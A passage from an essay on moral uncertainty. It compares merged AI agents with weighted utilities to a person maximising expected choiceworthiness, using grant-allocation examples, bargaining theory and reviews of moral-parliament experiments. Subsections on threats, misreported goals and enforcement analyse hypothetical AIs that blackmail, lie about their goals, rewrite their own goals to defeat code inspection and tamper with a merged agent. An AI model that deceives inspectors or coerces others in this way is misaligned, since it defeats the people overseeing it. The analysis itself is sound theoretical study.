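Suppose that the two columns of the grant table are the utility functions of two AIs, an all-species AI and a humans-only AI, and that their merged agent will award one grant. If *w* is the weight on the all-species AI and 1 − *w* is the weight on the humans-only AI, the sums are

a1 (cash transfers): 10*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10

a2 (leaflets): 20*w*

a3 (disease eradication): 15*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 + 6*w*

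a4 (migraine research): −50*w*.

Disease eradication wins if *w* is between 1/6 and 9/14, the same range as for Abdullah's credence under MEC. Cash transfers win at lower weights and leaflets at higher ones.

If the AIs have agreed on the disease eradication, they can give the merged agent any weight *w* between 1/6 and 9/14, but their choice will affect later decisions. Suppose a new proposal scores 25 for the all-species AI and 3 for the humans-only AI. A merged agent with *w* = 0.2 rejects it because it scores 7.4 against 10.2 for the disease eradication, while one with *w* = 0.6 funds it because it scores 16.2 against 12.6. So agreeing on today's grant does not settle the weights, and the AIs still have to bargain over the choices their successor might face.

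An agreement on an edge of the frontier causes a different problem. If the fallback is a coin toss over who awards the grant, Nash's rule selects a lottery with a 78% chance of disease eradication and a 22% chance of the leaflets. The merged agent will accept this lottery only if *w* is exactly 9/14. At that weight, both grants and every lottery between them score about 12.86. The merged agent has no reason to prefer a 22% chance of leaflets to a 90% chance, so its builders have to give it an extra rule for choosing the agreed lottery.

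A small change in the scores would also break the tie. If the leaflets turn out to score 20.01 for the all-species AI, the merged agent strictly prefers them to any lottery, and the humans-only AI gets 0 instead of the 7 it expected.

One proposed repair is a lexicographic tie-break, in which the merged agent maximises one weighted sum and then uses another to choose among the options that tie. This doesn't help here, because the tie-break selects either the disease eradication, if it favours the humans-only AI, or the leaflets, if it favours the all-species AI. Ordinary weights could already produce either result, and neither is the agreed lottery.

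*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows where tie-breaks do help. It proves that an outcome is on the Pareto frontier if and only if it survives a finite series of such rounds, with no negative weights and with a positive weight on every party in the last round. Some outcomes need more than one round. Suppose that one AI is so powerful that it insists on its maximum score of 1, that the other AI could also get 1 in that case, and that the frontier is curved, so that the first tiny sacrifice by the powerful AI would benefit the other enormously. Any positive weight on the weaker AI then makes the merged agent demand a sacrifice. With a weight of zero, the merged agent doesn't care whether the weaker AI gets 1 or nothing, so it needs a tie-break. But the paper also identifies cases in which one round with positive weights is enough, including a finite list of options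 with lotteries between them, like the grants.

Drawing the weights by lottery before the merger does fix the problem for the grants. The AIs could agree to a 22% chance of building a merged agent with *w* = 0.7 and a 78% chance of building one with *w* = 0.5. The first would fund the leaflets and the second the disease eradication, so the AIs' expected scores are 16.1 and 7, as agreed. Neither merged agent faces a tie, so a small error in the scores wouldn't change what it funds. The machine in Critch's model also generates random numbers at the start and uses them to choose between policies once and for all.

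But whichever AI loses the lottery will want to withdraw, so both must commit to it beforehand. Critch also suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves. The AIs could then aim for a particular point on it without a lottery, and would lose very little utility.

### Weights from a bargain and weights from credences

The two AIs don't have to decide how many all-species points a humans-only point is worth. If the humans-only AI multiplies all its utilities by ten, the range of weights that select the disease eradication shifts from between 1/6 and 9/14 to between 2/3 and 18/19, but the AIs can still build a merged agent that behaves exactly the same way. For the same reason, a weight of one half doesn't show that a merger treats its two builders equally.

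A morally uncertain person can't adjust the weights like this. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be Abdullah's credences in the all-species and humans-only views, and let *r* be the number of all-species points that one humans-only point is worth. If he maximises expected choiceworthiness, his weights satisfy

*w* / (1 − *w*) = *p*₁ / (*p*₂ × *r*).

The AIs can bargain over the left side of the equation and ignore the right, but Abdullah has to start from the right side. His credences should depend on the arguments for each view, so he can't raise one as a concession to the losing theory. If his credences are equal, the right side reduces to 1/*r*, but he still has to find *r*, either from the content of the theories or by normalising them.

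*Intertheoretic utility comparison* likens normalising moral theories to normalising the utilities of opposing agents. The analogy suits an outsider who wants to treat several people fairly and has to decide how much each person's preferences count. Agents that bargain for themselves don't need to normalise their utilities. In the post, each theory's scale can also depend on the other theories and on the credences. This is in effect what happens when a person applies Nash's rule to moral theories, because an imagined bargain between the theories then sets their weights.

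Armstrong suggested deriving the weights from the agents' power. Each agent assigns 0 to what it would get without a deal and 1 to what it would get by controlling all the other agent's decisions, and the agents then maximise the sum of these rescaled utilities. The galactic republic would gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug, while the slug could gain a galaxy from controlling the republic. Rescaling both gains to 1 magnifies the republic's utilities and shrinks the slug's, so the republic's preferences dominate the sum.

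This rule can leave an agent worse off than if it had refused the deal. Suppose that without a merger the all-species AI would have a 90% chance of awarding the grant, so the expected scores are 19 for the all-species AI and 1 for the humans-only AI. With complete control, the all-species AI would gain one more point and the humans-only AI would gain nine. The rule therefore counts one all-species point as nine humans-only points, and the merged agent funds the leaflets. The humans-only AI gets 0, although it could have expected 1 without the merger.

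Armstrong accepted such losses because an agent that doesn't know whom it will meet should gain more from the rule than it loses. In the comments on *Gains from trade*, Dai gave the example of two agents, Alice and Carol, who value resources linearly. If Alice starts with slightly more than Carol, the rule gives Alice everything. Another commenter pointed out that Alice should then refuse a gift that would enrich them both but leave Carol slightly ahead.

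These are strong objections to using the rule for a merger, because agents usually have some idea of how powerful they are, and the weaker one can refuse to merge. A moral theory can't refuse, but it also has no resources from which to calculate the weights.

### What agents have that theories lack

Two AIs own resources and have plans for using them, so their disagreement point is a matter of fact, whereas a person has to choose one for moral theories. The table shows how different facts would change the merger. It uses Nash's product with equal exponents, because each AI's power already affects its payoff at the disagreement point.

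| Without an agreement | Fallback scores | Agreement | Weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin decides which AI awards the grant | (15, 5) | 78% a3, 22% a2 | 9/14, with a lottery |
| The all-species AI has a 90% chance of awarding it | (19, 1) | 16% a3, 84% a2 | 9/14, with a lottery |
| The AIs fight and nobody awards a grant | (0, 0) | a3 | between 1/6 and 9/14 |
| The humans-only AI funds a4, as it threatened | (−50, 0) | a1 | below 1/6 |

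Between the first two rows, the balance of power changes from 1:1 to 9:1, but the weight stays at 9/14 because the extra power affects only the lottery. So when an agreement lies on an edge of the frontier, we can tell very little from the weights about whom the bargain favored.

The weights also don't guarantee that each party does at least as well as its fallback, which Critch lists as a limit of his result. In the first row, the humans-only AI can expect 5 on its own. At *w* = 9/14, a merged agent is indifferent between its options, so it could fund the leaflets for certain, which would give the humans-only AI 0. To guarantee that AI an expected 5, the two AIs have to add a clause that limits the leaflets' chance to 4/9 or less.

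Even when the fallback is real, each side has to estimate how it would turn out. Suppose the all-species AI thinks it has a 90% chance of winning a struggle for control, while the humans-only AI puts its own chance at 60%. The all-species AI will then reject any lottery that gives the leaflets less than an 80% chance, and the humans-only AI will reject any that gives them more than a 33% chance. So they can't agree on a merger, even though both would prefer the disease eradication to a fight that leaves nobody able to award a grant.

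#### Threats

An agent can also worsen the other side's fallback on purpose. In the last row of the table, the humans-only AI threatens to fund the migraine research if it doesn't get its way. If the threat is credible, the agreement moves from the lottery in the first row to the cash transfers. The humans-only AI's score rises from 7 to 10, and the all-species AI's falls from 16.1 to 10. Bostrom could forbid blackmail because his parliament is imaginary, but nobody can forbid it between two AIs. Armstrong distinguishes threats from offers by whether they make the status quo worse or better, which helps only if the agents already agree on what the status quo is.

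Binding commitments can make this worse. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in their demands before either discovers what the other has done.

The agenda therefore looks for changes to the way agents negotiate that would leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. In one example, two agents negotiate over a successor's values. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and if they fail to agree, the second will trigger a doomsday device. They could keep these demands but arrange in advance that a breakdown leads only to rival takeover attempts. This makes the disagreement point less terrible without requiring them to agree on a fair division. But the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges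 that agents might demand more if they expected conflict to be less harmful to them.

#### Misreported goals

An AI can get a better deal by lying about what it wants. Suppose the fallback is a fair coin toss, and the humans-only AI claims to value the disease eradication at 6 instead of 9. It then seems to have little to gain from a deal, so Nash's rule lowers the chance of the leaflets from 2/9 to 1/12. By its true utilities, the humans-only AI gets 8.25 instead of 7. The lie also lowers the weight at which the disease eradication and the leaflets tie, from 9/14 to 6/11. But if the AI claims a value of 5 or less, a merger appears to offer no gain, and the AI may lose the deal.

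Critch mentions two other lies that could benefit an AI. It might exaggerate how well it would do without merging, which moves the disagreement point, or misstate its beliefs so that the merged agent's decisions seem to matter more to it. Inspecting the AI's code may not solve the problem, because an AI that can edit its own goals could make a false report true before the inspection. It might do this if it would gain more from the better terms than it would lose by changing its goals.

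#### Enforcement

An AI that gives up everything it owns to a merged agent has to be sure of what it is getting. This problem doesn't arise when a person follows a moral parliament's verdict, because the theories have no assets to hand over and no way to cheat. Under the agreement in the first row of the table, the humans-only AI expects 7, compared with 5 if it refuses. But if it thinks the chance that the all-species AI has tampered with the merged agent to make it always fund the leaflets is above 2/7, or about 29%, it does better to refuse. The all-species AI must then either allow a more thorough inspection or offer better terms, such as a smaller chance of the leaflets.

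Dai's single inspection during construction is attractive because it could settle this question once, but it also makes the bargain permanent. After the transfer, neither builder has any resources left, so the merged agent's weights keep reflecting the balance of power at the time of the merger.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Fixed weights can be worse for both parties if they have different beliefs. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) uses an example from earlier work by Critch, in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27, while no robot with fixed weights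 can give both of them more than 20. In general, the machine must multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party assigned to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Dai had proposed averaging the two AIs' probabilities as well as their utilities, but a robot built that way would ignore the cake's color when dividing it. Desai and colleagues note that a party whose predictions fail may be tempted to stop cooperating.

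## Trials in software and with human subjects

Anyone who builds a moral parliament in software has to specify every number that a thought experiment can leave out. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained simulated agents under two voting rules, and each rule had a different flaw.

### Trolleys on a grid

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. Ecoffet and Lehman gave each moral theory its own reward function and fixed the agent's credence in each theory in advance. If the theories shared a scale, the agent could maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC). If they didn't, Ecoffet and Lehman wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the size of its rewards.

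Under a rule called Nash voting, each theory has a voter with the same budget. At each step, a voter can cast a vote of any size for or against each available action. The program multiplies each vote by the credence in that voter's theory, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Each vote uses up budget equal to its size, and a voter with no budget left cannot vote again in that episode. (In a variant, the budgets reflect the credences.) The voters train against one another, each trying to do as well as possible by its own theory. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, in which no voter could do better by changing only its own votes, and not to Nash's product of gains.

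The other rule, variance voting, rules out tactical voting. The program estimates how good each action is in the long run according to each theory, given how the agent will behave afterwards. It then divides each theory's estimates by their standard deviation and adds the results, weighted by credence.

The agents faced versions of the trolley problem on a small grid. A trolley moves towards a group of people, and the agent can reach a switch that diverts it towards a single bystander. The utilitarian reward counts everyone harmed, while the deontological reward counts only harm that the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. There was only one decision, so the voters had no reason to save votes and used them all. When an episode contained two trolley problems, and the number of people in the second was unknown during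 the first, the voters saved votes if the first had low stakes. As with Jenny's two choices, the theories could respond to stakes only when they faced more than one decision.

Variance voting responded to the number of people even in a single problem, because it is a broad method, meaning that it averages the variance over all the situations the agent meets.

In a second task, the agent could also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, and the side track held two people.

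| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Nash voting almost never selected diverting the trolley, even though that is the obvious compromise if X is large. Variance voting selected it when the credences were similar. For example, if X is 10, the credences are equal and we standardise the scores over these three actions alone, the totals are 0.97 for diverting, −0.43 for doing nothing and −0.55 for pushing.

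The Nash voters did sometimes compromise if they had trained against opponents whose theory they could not predict. So they usually failed to compromise partly because each voter could predict its rival's theory, and the one with more credence could always outbid the other. They also had no way to make deals, and deals are what produce compromise in Newberry and Ord's parliament.

Variance voting failed when the agent could also set off a "doomsday" that harms a great many people. This option scores −300 on the utilitarian view and −10 on the deontological one, and both theories rank it last. Yet adding it to the original trolley problem often changed the agent's choice under variance voting from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, though it did not affect Nash voting. If we again standardise within the one choice and set X at 10, an agent using variance voting needs a utilitarian credence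 above 0.5 to divert the trolley without the doomsday option, and above about 0.77 with it. The migraine research (a4) changed Abdullah's decision in the same way. Ecoffet and Lehman note that a program could delete the doomsday option because both theories rank it last, but they do not see how to extend this to harder cases.

These were tiny worlds with payoffs that the experimenters wrote by hand. Even so, training under Nash voting often failed to converge, and in some cases there may be no stable outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman also warn, though they did not test this, that a voter might learn on its own to blackmail a rival theory by steering the agent into situations where the rival has a lot at stake, so that the rival uses up its budget.

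### Dividing a donor's money

The *Moral Parliament Tool*, a website built by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lets donors try several rules on the same problem. The user seats delegates for various worldviews, each of which combines a moral theory with an attitude to risk. Each worldview has weights from 0 to 1 for such things as different species, present and future individuals, pleasure, and justice. The tool includes 19 hypothetical projects. Each has a profile of whom it benefits and how, its odds of succeeding or backfiring, and a "scale", roughly the value it would create if it succeeded and one gave full weight to all its effects. The tool combines these to score each project under each worldview.

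This procedure fixes how stakes compare across moral theories before the delegates meet. Because it sets full importance at 1 on every worldview, the stakes will often be higher on a worldview where both humans and shrimp matter than on one where only humans do. That may be right, but it is a substantial assumption, and MEC's recommendations depend on it.

Rethink Priorities used the tool to model the effective altruism community, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. In a 2019 survey, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. Rethink Priorities therefore gave two thirds of the seats to various utilitarian views. The parliament divided its money among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

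| Rule | Recommended spending |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A broad mixture, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace, Nash bargaining | The most even spread |

The projects had diminishing returns, which favours spreading the money, but the same general pattern appeared without diminishing returns. A donor who settled every moral and factual question could therefore still end up funding only shrimp or almost everything, depending on the rule. The seats here also represent how many people hold each view, which may not match the credences any one of them should have.

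The results also depended on factual assumptions. The Cassandra Fund, a project that campaigns for laws against existential threats, did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting at its default scale, which was already more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. With ten times the scale, it did well under MEC and Nash bargaining but still not under approval voting. Nash bargaining does not depend on the units in which a theory measures value, but making a single project ten times larger changes how the theory compares its options.

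The tool's designers spent many hours arguing over the settings and found it hard to agree, although they wanted the tool mainly for teaching. They also doubt that it represents deontologists well, since deontologists may care more about whether an act is permissible than about how much value it produces. *Navigating bioethical disagreements*, Rethink Priorities' later application of the tool to public health, uses projects of roughly the same scale so that only the moral differences affect the result.

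### Language models as delegates

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggested that a powerful AI could simulate a moral parliament to decide how to act, but added that this would not guarantee beneficial behaviour.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed such a system, the Automated Moral Parliament. Each delegate consists of three language models. A generator answers a moral question in line with the delegate's theory. Each answer then passes to the other delegates, whose modifiers edit it to suit their own theories while keeping it acceptable to the rest. Each delegate's evaluator then scores every answer from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins. The delegates are meant to believe that proportional chances voting will decide the outcome, but the design actually uses range voting, which Newberry and Ord identify with MEC. Any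 bargaining would have to happen during the editing.

The team tested only the evaluators. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers to moral questions that people had scored for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then asked each chatbot to score 20 more. As a baseline, the chatbots also gave each of the 20 answers a single moral score without seeing any examples. Relative to this baseline, total squared error fell from 4.60 to 2.98 for Claude, from 12.23 to 3.39 for Bard and from 10.6 to 3.78 for ChatGPT, an average reduction of 57.3%.

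This comparison favours the parliament. One answer, which rejects taking organs from prisoners, has target scores of 0.9, 0 and 0.7, and no single number can match all three. Over the 20 test questions, even the best possible single scores would have a total error of about 2.77. Most of Claude's error of 4.60 was therefore unavoidable, and a perfect single-score evaluator would have beaten all three parliaments. The parliament's chatbots also had 40 examples to learn from. In the test, they imitated three sets of human scores fairly well, but they did not negotiate or vote.

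Systems from 2025 onwards include debates. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, had OpenAI's o3 model play two panels of six characters, who debated how to allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. The characters made opening statements, replied to one another and voted by secret ballot on four fixed policies. A consequentialist, a virtue ethicist, a disability-rights advocate and an intensive-care nurse sat on both panels. A Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist joined them on one, and a Kantian and a legal adviser on the other. Both panels chose a weighted lottery that never takes a ventilator from a patient already using it, but their arguments and coalitions differed. The four shared characters changed their final positions between panels.

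Each panel met only once, and o3's answers vary at random, so some of those changes might have appeared even if the same panel had met twice. Each of the six characters had one vote, which amounts to a credence of one sixth in each.

Debate can also change the delegates' moral judgements. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that groups of identical language models became more utilitarian after discussing a dilemma, for reasons that differed between models. Human groups show a similar shift, but the usual explanations for it did not fit the models. This is a problem for a parliament because, if discussion alone makes delegates more utilitarian, utilitarianism has more influence than its credence warrants.

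Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a model to reach agreements, using 1,100 invented dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed characters, such as one who wants to cut costs and one who wants the highest quality. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, played one character and had up to seven turns to agree on a concrete plan with a frozen copy of itself, which played the other. The reward was 0 if they didn't agree. Otherwise, it was a second model's score, from 0 to 5, for how far the result promoted "collective agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. On 100 new conflicts, the trained model resolved disagreements much better than a version trained without negotiation, and promoted collective agency about equally well.

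That is progress in reaching agreement, but the training did little to reward the model for representing its character well. The reward depended on the shared goal and fell to zero without a deal, so a delegate that conceded everything could score as highly as one that bargained hard. A moral parliament needs delegates that refuse any agreement worse for their theory than the disagreement point.

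### Ranks instead of credences

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that uses no credences. It ranks the moral theories, allowing ties, and chooses a whole sequence of actions whose results are uncertain. For each way a plan could turn out, it looks for objections that someone could raise afterwards. A theory supports an objection if, by its standards, another plan could have led to a better outcome and also looked better in advance. The objection is dropped if a higher-ranked theory favours the original plan. The planner multiplies the number of objections to each outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the plan with the lowest total.

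In the test case, Hal has lost his insulin and will get more in 200 minutes. He has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes without it. He could take some from his neighbour Carla, who would then have a 10% chance of dying in every ten minutes. When Hal's welfare and Carla's had equal rank, the planner had him steal the insulin, with an objection total of 0.109. Adding an absolute rule against stealing, also of equal rank, raised the total to 0.237 but didn't change the plan. When Carla's welfare ranked first, the planner had Hal stay at home.

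A ranking cannot express moderate doubt. If Carla's welfare ranks even one place above Hal's, he may not expose her to the slightest risk to save his own life, and if his ranks higher, any chance of saving him justifies endangering her. Equal ranks allow a compromise, but then the planner cannot treat one theory as somewhat more likely than another. The method is also practical only for small problems. This problem had 286 combinations of situation and time and took well under a second to solve, but Kolker and colleagues expect computing time to grow exponentially.

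### Overruling every theory

Almost every rule so far respects the weak Pareto principle, under which the combined ranking places one option above another whenever all the theories do. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, show that a rule can violate this principle if it lets the credence in a theory vary with the action being judged. This refinement seems sensible because a theory may assess some actions more reliably than others.

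In one example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either the insulin in the left-hand room of a burning hospital or the unconscious patient in the right-hand room. Act utilitarianism, under which each act is judged by its consequences, has a credence of 0.6. A two-level version, under which an agent follows a rule where one applies and otherwise calculates consequences, has a credence of 0.4. The left room scores one point higher under both theories.

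| | Score, left | Score, right | Credence for left | Credence for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.20 | 2.61 | | |

The robot's computer is too slow to predict consequences well, so the robot multiplies its credence in any judgement that relies on prediction by 0.1. For the left room, this reduces the two theories' credences to 0.06 and 0.04, which return to 0.6 and 0.4 when rescaled to add up to 1. For the right room, the two-level theory has a simple rule about saving lives, so it needs no prediction. Its credence stays at 0.4 while the other theory's falls to 0.06, and rescaling gives 0.87 and 0.13. MEC then sends the robot to the right, against the judgement of both theories.

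Szabo and Modgil prove that the same thing can happen with a broad class of rules and adjustments. They compare it to Simpson's paradox and do not regard it as a defect. In one case of the paradox, at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the average for the left room relies mostly on the theory that gives low scores, and the average for the right room relies mostly on the theory that gives high ones.

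But this depends on the theories' zero points, which are arbitrary. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, they become 1 and 0, and the left room wins by 1 to 0. Such changes don't affect the result under ordinary MEC, because it uses the same credences for every option, and on any single set of credences the left room wins by exactly one point. A robot that is uncertain about its predictions would do better to include that uncertainty in the scores than to adjust the credences.

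### What people call a compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to judge between adding benefits and multiplying them. Their subjects were American adults on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with 102 in each of four conditions. Each question described three health proposals and their effects on three equally large groups, and asked which proposal was the "best compromise". One question concerned savings on a medical visit, in dollars:

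| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | **132,651** |

Where the two rules disagreed, subjects who saw only the numbers chose the option with the highest product in 116 of 216 answers (54%) and the option with the highest sum in 37 (17%). Among other subjects, who also saw charts of the sums, the products or both, the product's share rose to between 67% and 76%, depending on the charts, and the sum's was between 11% and 18%. The product rule also did better than a rule that maximises the benefit to the worst-off group, and better than a sum with a penalty for inequality, however large the penalty.

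The result without charts is less reliable than it looks. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of answers given without charts selected it, compared with 33% expected from random guessing, so many subjects probably found the numbers hard to understand. With charts, between 64% and 76% of answers selected it. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged people to look for a proposal that gives every group something. Moore and colleagues do not think that anyone was multiplying in their head, and suggest that future work look at other ways of modelling agreement.

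GPT-4 answered the same questions, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of charts. It favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But in the main set of questions, when the same option was best under both rules, GPT-4 usually chose it no more often than chance. Smaller models were closer to guessing throughout. These models are now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

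The two rules rarely disagree in practice. Moore and colleagues applied them to three existing collections of moral judgements and found that the rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine project on self-driving cars, 3 of 291 in another collection and 1,521 of 98,694 in the third. The last figure is about 1.5%, although the paper's table lists it as 15%.

The experiment was a fair test of the sum, because all three groups' benefits were in the same unit, and the subjects still preferred the product. But the groups consisted of people, who, unlike theories, can have a claim to a fair share. Someone could therefore share the subjects' intuitions about health care and still use MEC for moral doubt. The finding seems more relevant to a merger, where each of the two parties wants something from the agreement.

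### Four checks on a built parliament

A builder can learn a lot about a parliament by making changes that arguably should not matter and checking whether the verdict changes. The table shows the results of four such changes to Abdullah's grants, starting from a1, a2 and a3. The changes are to multiply the humans-only scores by ten, add the migraine research (a4), split the all-species view into two identical halves, and decide the catering contract at the same time. Credences are equal except in the My Favourite Theory row, where the all-species view gets 0.6 because that method needs a favourite.

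| Rule | Rescale a theory | Add a dominated option | Split a theory | Bundle two choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | no change | no change | a2 to a1 | no change |
| MEC on the raw scores | a3 to a1 | no change | no change | no change |
| MEC with equal ranges or variances over the menu | no change | a3 to a1 | no change | a3 to a1 |
| Nash product, worst of the frontier as disagreement point | no change | no change | no change | a3 to a1 |
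| Moral marketplace | no change | no change | chance of a2 rises from 22% to 30% | lottery to a1 |

Here a1 is the cash transfers, a2 is the leaflets and a3 is the disease eradication. If a program's verdict changes where the table shows no change for its rule, the program probably contains a mistake.

A real application of the donation tool shows why the first check is worth running. Rethink Priorities used the tool to compare charities under several sets of moral weights, including those of the charity evaluator GiveWell and an "income-focused" set that values extra income ten times as much. Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families, scores 826 on GiveWell's weights and 8,183 on the income-focused ones. MiracleFeet, which treats clubfoot, scores 1,299 and 3,633. Ignoring diminishing returns, MEC with equal credences favours Heifer by a combined 9,009 to 4,932. But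 the designers could have expressed the focus on income by making everything else a tenth as valuable instead. All the income-focused scores would then be a tenth as large, and MEC would favour MiracleFeet by 1,662 to 1,644.

Kolker and colleagues' planner should pass the second check, because it discards dominated plans before looking for objections. Under its own definitions, it can fail the third, because including a theory twice doubles the number of objections from that theory.

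Parliaments of language models need the same checks, but each check needs repeated runs because the verdict may change by chance. A builder could hold the same debate 50 times with one utilitarian delegate with two votes, and 50 times with two utilitarian delegates with one vote each. To mimic rescaling a theory, the builder could rewrite a delegate's instructions so that it calls every wrong "monstrous" instead of "bad" but keeps the same preferences.

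A method can pass all four checks and still give bad advice. If Abdullah used a broad normalisation, none of the four changes would affect his decision. But his choice of grant would depend on which set of proposals he had measured the spread over, and the checks do not test whether that set was a good one. Failing a check is not always a fault either. If two theories share a unit, multiplying one theory's scores by ten means claiming that ten times as much is at stake, and the verdict should reflect that.

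Software can show that a rule has a consequence its supporters overlooked, and surveys can show how many people dislike that consequence, but neither can establish that a morally uncertain person ought to avoid it. For example, Ecoffet and Lehman counted it as a failure when an agent ignored the number of people on the track, because they already believed that stakes should matter. Someone who thinks that stakes can't be compared across theories could see nothing wrong with the agent's behavior.

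## Judging whether a merged agent is one agent with a fixed parliament

A merged agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum does the same arithmetic as a person who maximises expected choiceworthiness (MEC). This suggests the thesis that a merged agent chooses exactly as a morally uncertain person would if her credences, and the scale on which she compares her theories, never changed. It would be one agent containing a moral parliament whose seats nobody could reassign.

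If we treat the builders' utility functions as two moral theories, the merged agent and the uncertain person agree on every possible set of options when the ratio of the agent's first weight to its second equals *p*₁ / (*p*₂ × *r*), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the person's credences in the two theories and *r* is how many points on the first theory one point on the second is worth.

So every merged agent with positive weights has many morally uncertain counterparts. Weights of 2 to 1 match a person who has a credence of 2/3 in the first theory and thinks the two theories' units are equal. They also match a person who splits their credence evenly but thinks a unit on the first theory is worth two on the second.

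The thesis holds only for people who follow MEC. A merged agent with equal weights funds disease eradication (a3), which Abdullah would never fund under My Favourite Theory.

### When the choices are the same

With equal weights, the merged agent gives the four grants totals of 10, 10, 12 and −25. Abdullah gets the same totals from the raw scores if his credences are equal. Somebody could also build an AI from scratch that values the grants at these totals. All three would fund a3 and make the same choices between lotteries over the grants. An observer who saw only these choices could not tell that two of the three had each combined two columns of scores.

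Moral evidence can make Abdullah choose differently from the other two, but only if it is strong enough. If a book raises his credence in the all-species view to 0.6, he still funds a3. He switches to the leaflets (a2) if he becomes certain that animals count, and to the cash transfers (a1) if he becomes certain that only humans do. The merged agent funds a3 in every case, because its weights came from a deal between its builders, and a proof that animals matter would not change that deal.

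### What the answer is worth

MacAskill and colleagues calculate the value of moral information the way a decision theorist calculates the value of a weather forecast. They take the expected choiceworthiness of the decision a person would make with the information and subtract that of the decision she would make without it.

If Abdullah decides now, he expects a score of 12 from a3. If he first learns which view is true, he has an even chance of funding a2 for a score of 20 or a1 for a score of 10, which averages 15. Learning the answer is therefore worth 3 points to him. It is worth nothing to the merged agent, because a3 remains its best option, with a total of 12, whatever the answer is.

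A less reliable source is worth less. If a source is right 80% of the time, Abdullah will end up with a credence in the all-species view of either 0.8, and fund a2 for an expected 16, or 0.2, and fund a3 for an expected 10.2. The average is 13.1, so the source is worth 1.1 points. A source that is right 60% of the time can't change his decision, so it is worth no more to him than to the merged agent.

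Moral information can be worth a lot. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, the head of a foundation has $10 million. For every $100, she can provide a year of healthy human life through malaria nets or let 3,800 hens live outside cages. She is 99% sure that helping the hens has no value, and has 1% credence that each hen helped is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On present evidence she should fund the nets, which would provide 100,000 healthy years, while helping the hens has an expected value equal to 38,000. But she should be willing to spend up to $2.7 million to find out for certain whether helping the hens has value. In another example, a student is 95% sure that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers. She should be willing to spend more than 16 years of a 40-year career studying ethics if that would settle the question. Both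 examples are idealised, since no amount of study would produce certainty.

A person's scale can also change. Someone who thinks animal welfare is a ten-thousandth as important as human welfare might come to think the two equally important. That could mean that animals matter far more than she thought, or that humans matter far less. MacAskill and colleagues apply both interpretations to a man choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal. With their numbers, he should give up the chicken once his credence in equality passes about 0.9% if equality means that animals matter more, but only once it passes about 98.9% if it means that humans matter less.

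Two AIs that are certain of their goals lose nothing by building a successor that ignores such discoveries, because neither regards the weights as an estimate of anything. A person who copied her present credences into a machine as permanent weights could lose a great deal, because the machine would keep giving the hens their 1% even after she had found out whether they mattered.

### Bets that look like learning

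Two AIs could still build a merged agent that sacrifices points for moral information. When builders disagree about the facts, the best compromise shifts weight towards whichever builder predicts better, as Critch showed. Suppose each AI is certain that an oracle, asked which column is the true moral theory, will name that AI's own column. Both will then prefer a successor that asks the oracle and follows the column it names. They expect 20 and 10 from this successor, and 15 and 9 from a3. With equal weights, the successor should sacrifice up to 3 points for the answer, the same as Abdullah.

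But this merged agent has no moral doubts. Its weights move because it is settling a bet between its builders. So to tell whether an agent is morally uncertain, we need to know both whether its weights move and why. The case may be rare in practice, since an AI can want something without believing that morality requires it.

### Delegates who are already certain

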